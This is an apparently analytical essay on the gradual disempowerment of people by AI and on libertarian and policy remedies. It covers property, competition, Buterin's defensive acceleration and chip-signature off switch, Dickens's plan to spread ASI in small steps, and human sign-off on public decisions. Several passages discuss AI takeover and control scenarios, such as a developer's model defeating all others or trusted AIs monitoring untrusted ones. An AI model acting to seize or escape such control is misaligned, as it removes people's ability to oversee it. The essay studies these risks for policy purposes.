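People who lose their jobs can still own property. If AI makes capital more productive, shareholders and pension savers will gain, and the law will protect their property whether or not anyone needs their labour. This argument holds for people with savings, but the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of household-held shares, so many people would have little to protect.

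Even owners of capital could lose control while growing richer. Suppose AI makes capital grow by 20 percent a year, and a family spends three-quarters of its return while other owners reinvest everything. The family's wealth grows by 5 percent a year. After 20 years it is about 2.7 times as rich, but total capital has grown 38-fold, so the family's share has fallen by 93 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet their basic needs. Many people would happily accept relative disempowerment, but it becomes dangerous if the richer owners outbid them for land and energy or persuade the government to change the rules of ownership.

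ScheerPost's *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards* (2026) argues that both sides of the AI debate ask who should hold power, when they should ask "what rights everyone else holds against whoever ends up holding it". Ronald Coase, the economist named in the title, showed that people can often bargain to an efficient outcome once the law says clearly who owns what. An efficient bargain can still leave one side poor, because how each side fares depends on who held the rights to begin with. Clear property rights would therefore protect people against disempowerment only if the law gave them something valuable to own.

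Competition is the usual libertarian answer to private power, and it does limit what any one company can do. Customers can leave a company that abuses them if they can afford to. R Street's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* notes that businesses which build on large models already complain about the cost of switching. A more serious problem is that competition itself pushes companies to hand decisions to AI. Ten competing insurers would have more reason to replace their claims staff than a monopoly with comfortable profits. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that organisations that embraced the machine world have done best for decades and, whatever their original goal, converge on "giving more of oneself to it".

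Past automation gives grounds for optimism. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, yet their descendants are far richer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that displaced workers moved to tasks the machines could not do, and that AI may leave no such tasks. Economists sometimes answer that people would still find work wherever their disadvantage was smallest. They might, but the pay could be very low. If an AI system can do an hour of someone's work for $1 of computing, an employer has little reason to pay that person more than $1 for it. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million to about 3 million in the half-century after tractors arrived. People, unlike horses, can own shares and vote, so the comparison mainly shows how much they would depend on property and politics if their work paid so little.

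### Concentration with and without regulation

Many opponents of regulation agree that concentrated private power is dangerous but expect regulation to create it faster. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that licensing proposals would restrict frontier AI to a few companies, which could then shape what people believe. ScheerPost cites Stigler and says that "there is no version of AI safety regulation that escapes this". Duncan calls the outcome "techno-feudalism by statute".

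The risk of capture by the biggest firms is a serious objection to licensing every powerful model, but a much weaker one to a law like SB 53, which requires little of small companies. Stigler's own oil-quota figures also contradict the claim that the biggest firms capture every rule. Concentration has also happened without a licensing law. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that the best models, the largest computing clusters and many leading researchers are now inside a few closed companies, and that the universities behind much of the underlying science can barely get access to the results. Even R Street, a free-market institute, says a handful of firms increasingly control data and computing power.

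Konwinski takes hope from the internet, which stayed open although telecom and computing incumbents had strong incentives to close it. Frontier AI is harder to keep open, because a student could run an early internet server on a cheap computer but can't train a frontier model on one.

Most of the 2026 evidence on delegation comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude's share of its research grew rapidly during the year, which suggests how quickly an organisation can hand over skilled work. Mowshowitz reports that rival executives accused Anthropic of wanting people to surrender decisions to superintelligent systems, which Amodei angrily denied. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants people to keep control by using trusted AI systems to watch the others, but admits that developers will fail on their current path.

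This evidence falls well short of showing that gradual disempowerment has begun. An AI laboratory is probably the easiest place in the economy to automate AI work, and leading a task under supervision is different from choosing the company's purpose. A market with few sellers also doesn't prove that their customers have lost political influence. Better evidence would be a lasting fall in the share of national income that goes to wages, or officials who could no longer explain or reverse the decisions their systems made. Apollo Research wants governments to require AI companies to report how much of their own work they have automated. These reports would cost little to produce, and requiring them would not ban any activity.

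### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, has tried to find a middle position between central control and leaving everything to the market. In *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), he welcomed rapid progress but denied that the pursuit of profit would automatically steer it in good directions. He proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc: building technologies that protect people faster than ones that harm them, and choosing technologies that spread power.

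Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues that defence and decentralisation belong together because free, decentralised societies do well when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he says, people either fight until the strongest rule or accept a permanent protector. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which cheap air testers detect the virus, buildings filter their air, and anyone can download instructions for a vaccine. About 60 percent of people follow basic precautions, and the outbreak dies out without compulsory lockdowns.

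Duncan's fears show where such work is needed. In his first job, planning electrical infrastructure, he learned that power and water companies still control equipment through protocols such as Modbus, which dates from 1979 and has no encryption. In many places, anyone who can reach a device can send it commands. Replacing that equipment would protect the public from criminals, hostile states and runaway AI, and a supporter of limited government could back it without believing in superintelligence. But utilities have had decades to do this, so someone will probably have to pay them or compel them to do it.

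One of Buterin's suggestions is to make the owners of hacked equipment liable when an AI system uses it to cause a catastrophe. Under that rule, a company in Hugging Face's position could owe damages after a far worse attack. This would encourage better security, but it seems harsh on a victim who took reasonable care.

If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. Each signature would cover all the chips or none, so officials could not use the switch to punish one company, a concern raised by the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The system would still give three institutions power over much of the world economy, because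 any one of them could stop the chips by refusing to sign.

D/acc deals better with attacks and coups than with people's slow loss of economic importance. Air testers, for example, can protect people's health but won't help them keep their jobs. Buterin proposes to address the economic danger by building AI tools that respond constantly to a person's intentions, and eventually by connecting people and machines through brain–computer interfaces. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies to this proposal too, because a company that waits for human responses will often lose to one that doesn't.

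In November 2026, Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* attacked a plan, defended by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which safety-minded laboratories race ahead, pause near the point of danger, make one AI system safe and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to openly trying to dominate the world, because in both cases people who are sure of their own goodness race to build the most powerful AI first. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) also reports his objection that promises to share the wealth might benefit only citizens of the winning company's country, as people elsewhere would have no enforceable claim.

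### Giving everyone an AI

If it is dangerous for only a few people to have superhuman AI, a natural response is to give it to everyone. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) describes how this might work. Everyone would first receive a capable assistant that falls short of superintelligence. Developers would then keep improving the technology indefinitely, giving everyone each new version and making each step small enough that the new system could not defeat all the old ones together. A developer that kept a new model for itself would therefore be unable to defeat everyone else.

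How small the steps must be depends on who owns the chips. Suppose strength equals computing power multiplied by model quality, and everyone else can unite against one developer. A developer with a quarter of the world's computing power would be outmatched until its new model was three times as effective per chip as the old one. With 40 percent, the limit falls to 1.5 times. With half, any improvement would be enough to win. The plan therefore needs dispersed computing power as well as dispersed models. Personal assistants that run on a company's servers would not count, since the company could switch them off.

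Dickens gives the gradual approach perhaps a 1 to 10 percent chance of avoiding the problem of a developer that refuses to share. He much prefers a pause, and doubts that spreading AI would be easier than pausing. Keeping the steps small would still require a binding treaty, chip monitoring and a way to shut down anyone who cheated. Libertarians who hope that distributing AI will avoid the need for a world authority may therefore need such an authority to keep the distribution even.

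Success would also bring dangers. If attack is easier than defence, one malicious owner could do catastrophic damage, which is why Buterin insists on building defences. Many powerful agents with different goals might fight wars or threaten torture to get their way. Dickens also points out that civil liberties protect only those who can claim them. Factory-farmed chickens would not have personal assistants, and conscious digital minds might not either.

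### Comparing the remedies

Kulveit and colleagues don't think anyone has a convincing plan to stop gradual disempowerment. The main proposals address different parts of it.

| Remedy | What it could preserve | What it leaves unsolved | Power the state would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition law** | A choice of suppliers | Pressure on every firm to replace people | To block mergers, order access or break up companies |
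| **Broad ownership** | Income without work | Influence over what the economy does | To tax, or to hold shares for citizens |
| **Open models** | Independence from one supplier | Access to chips; misuse | Little, apart from tolerating open releases |
| **Human control of public decisions** | Officials whom voters can hold responsible | Private automation | None over companies; it binds the state |

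Competition law moves slowly compared with AI. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies in September 2025. Enforcers could act faster on a narrow problem, such as contracts that make it expensive for a business to switch models. The same law makes it risky for AI companies to slow down together, so stricter enforcement could intensify the race. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, Schneier doubts that subsidies for start-ups would help, because the big companies sell start-ups computing power and often acquire them. He proposes that the government build its own models. That would create a competitor that doesn't need to make a profit, but it would also give the state an AI supplier that could not easily refuse what Anthropic refused.

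**Broad ownership** would replace wages most directly. In the invented country, workers lose $315 billion in take-home pay. The government could replace this by taking a little under a third of AI profits on top of the existing tax. Protecting the payments from politicians would be harder. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's highest court upheld the cut because residents had no right to the money without a vote of the legislature. Shares held in people's own names would be safer, though some people would sell them early and end up with nothing.

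Amodei has imagined an economy in which AI systems decide how to distribute resources to people. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) objects that this looks "rather close to a benevolent dictator". People might live comfortably under such a system, but they would have no way to enforce their demands.

Open models appeal to Duncan's side of the debate because nobody can take them back once they are released. In July 2026 an industry letter opposed banning them. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a ban but wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, calls this a ban in practice. Whether that is fair depends on the test. One that checked for help with biological weapons might block few models, while one that required the developer to prevent all later misuse would block every open release.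 Open models spread control over AI, but that doesn't preserve the need for people, and they could speed up the displacement of workers by making their replacements cheaper.

**Human control of public decisions** fits limited government best of the remedies, because it restrains the state and leaves private exchange alone. A legislature could require a named official to make or approve any decision to imprison someone, stop their benefits or use force against them, and to give reasons that a court could review. Australia showed the need for this after 2015. Its government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to accuse welfare recipients of owing money, with far less human checking than before. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people until lawsuits ended the practice.

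Unlike insurers, governments do not lose customers to cheaper rivals, so they can keep people in these jobs for longer. But they compete with other states, and generals will want an exemption when an enemy's weapons react in milliseconds. An official who approves a thousand AI recommendations a day also has very little control over the decisions. A useful law would therefore limit how many cases one person may decide and require agencies to report how often their staff overrule the AI.
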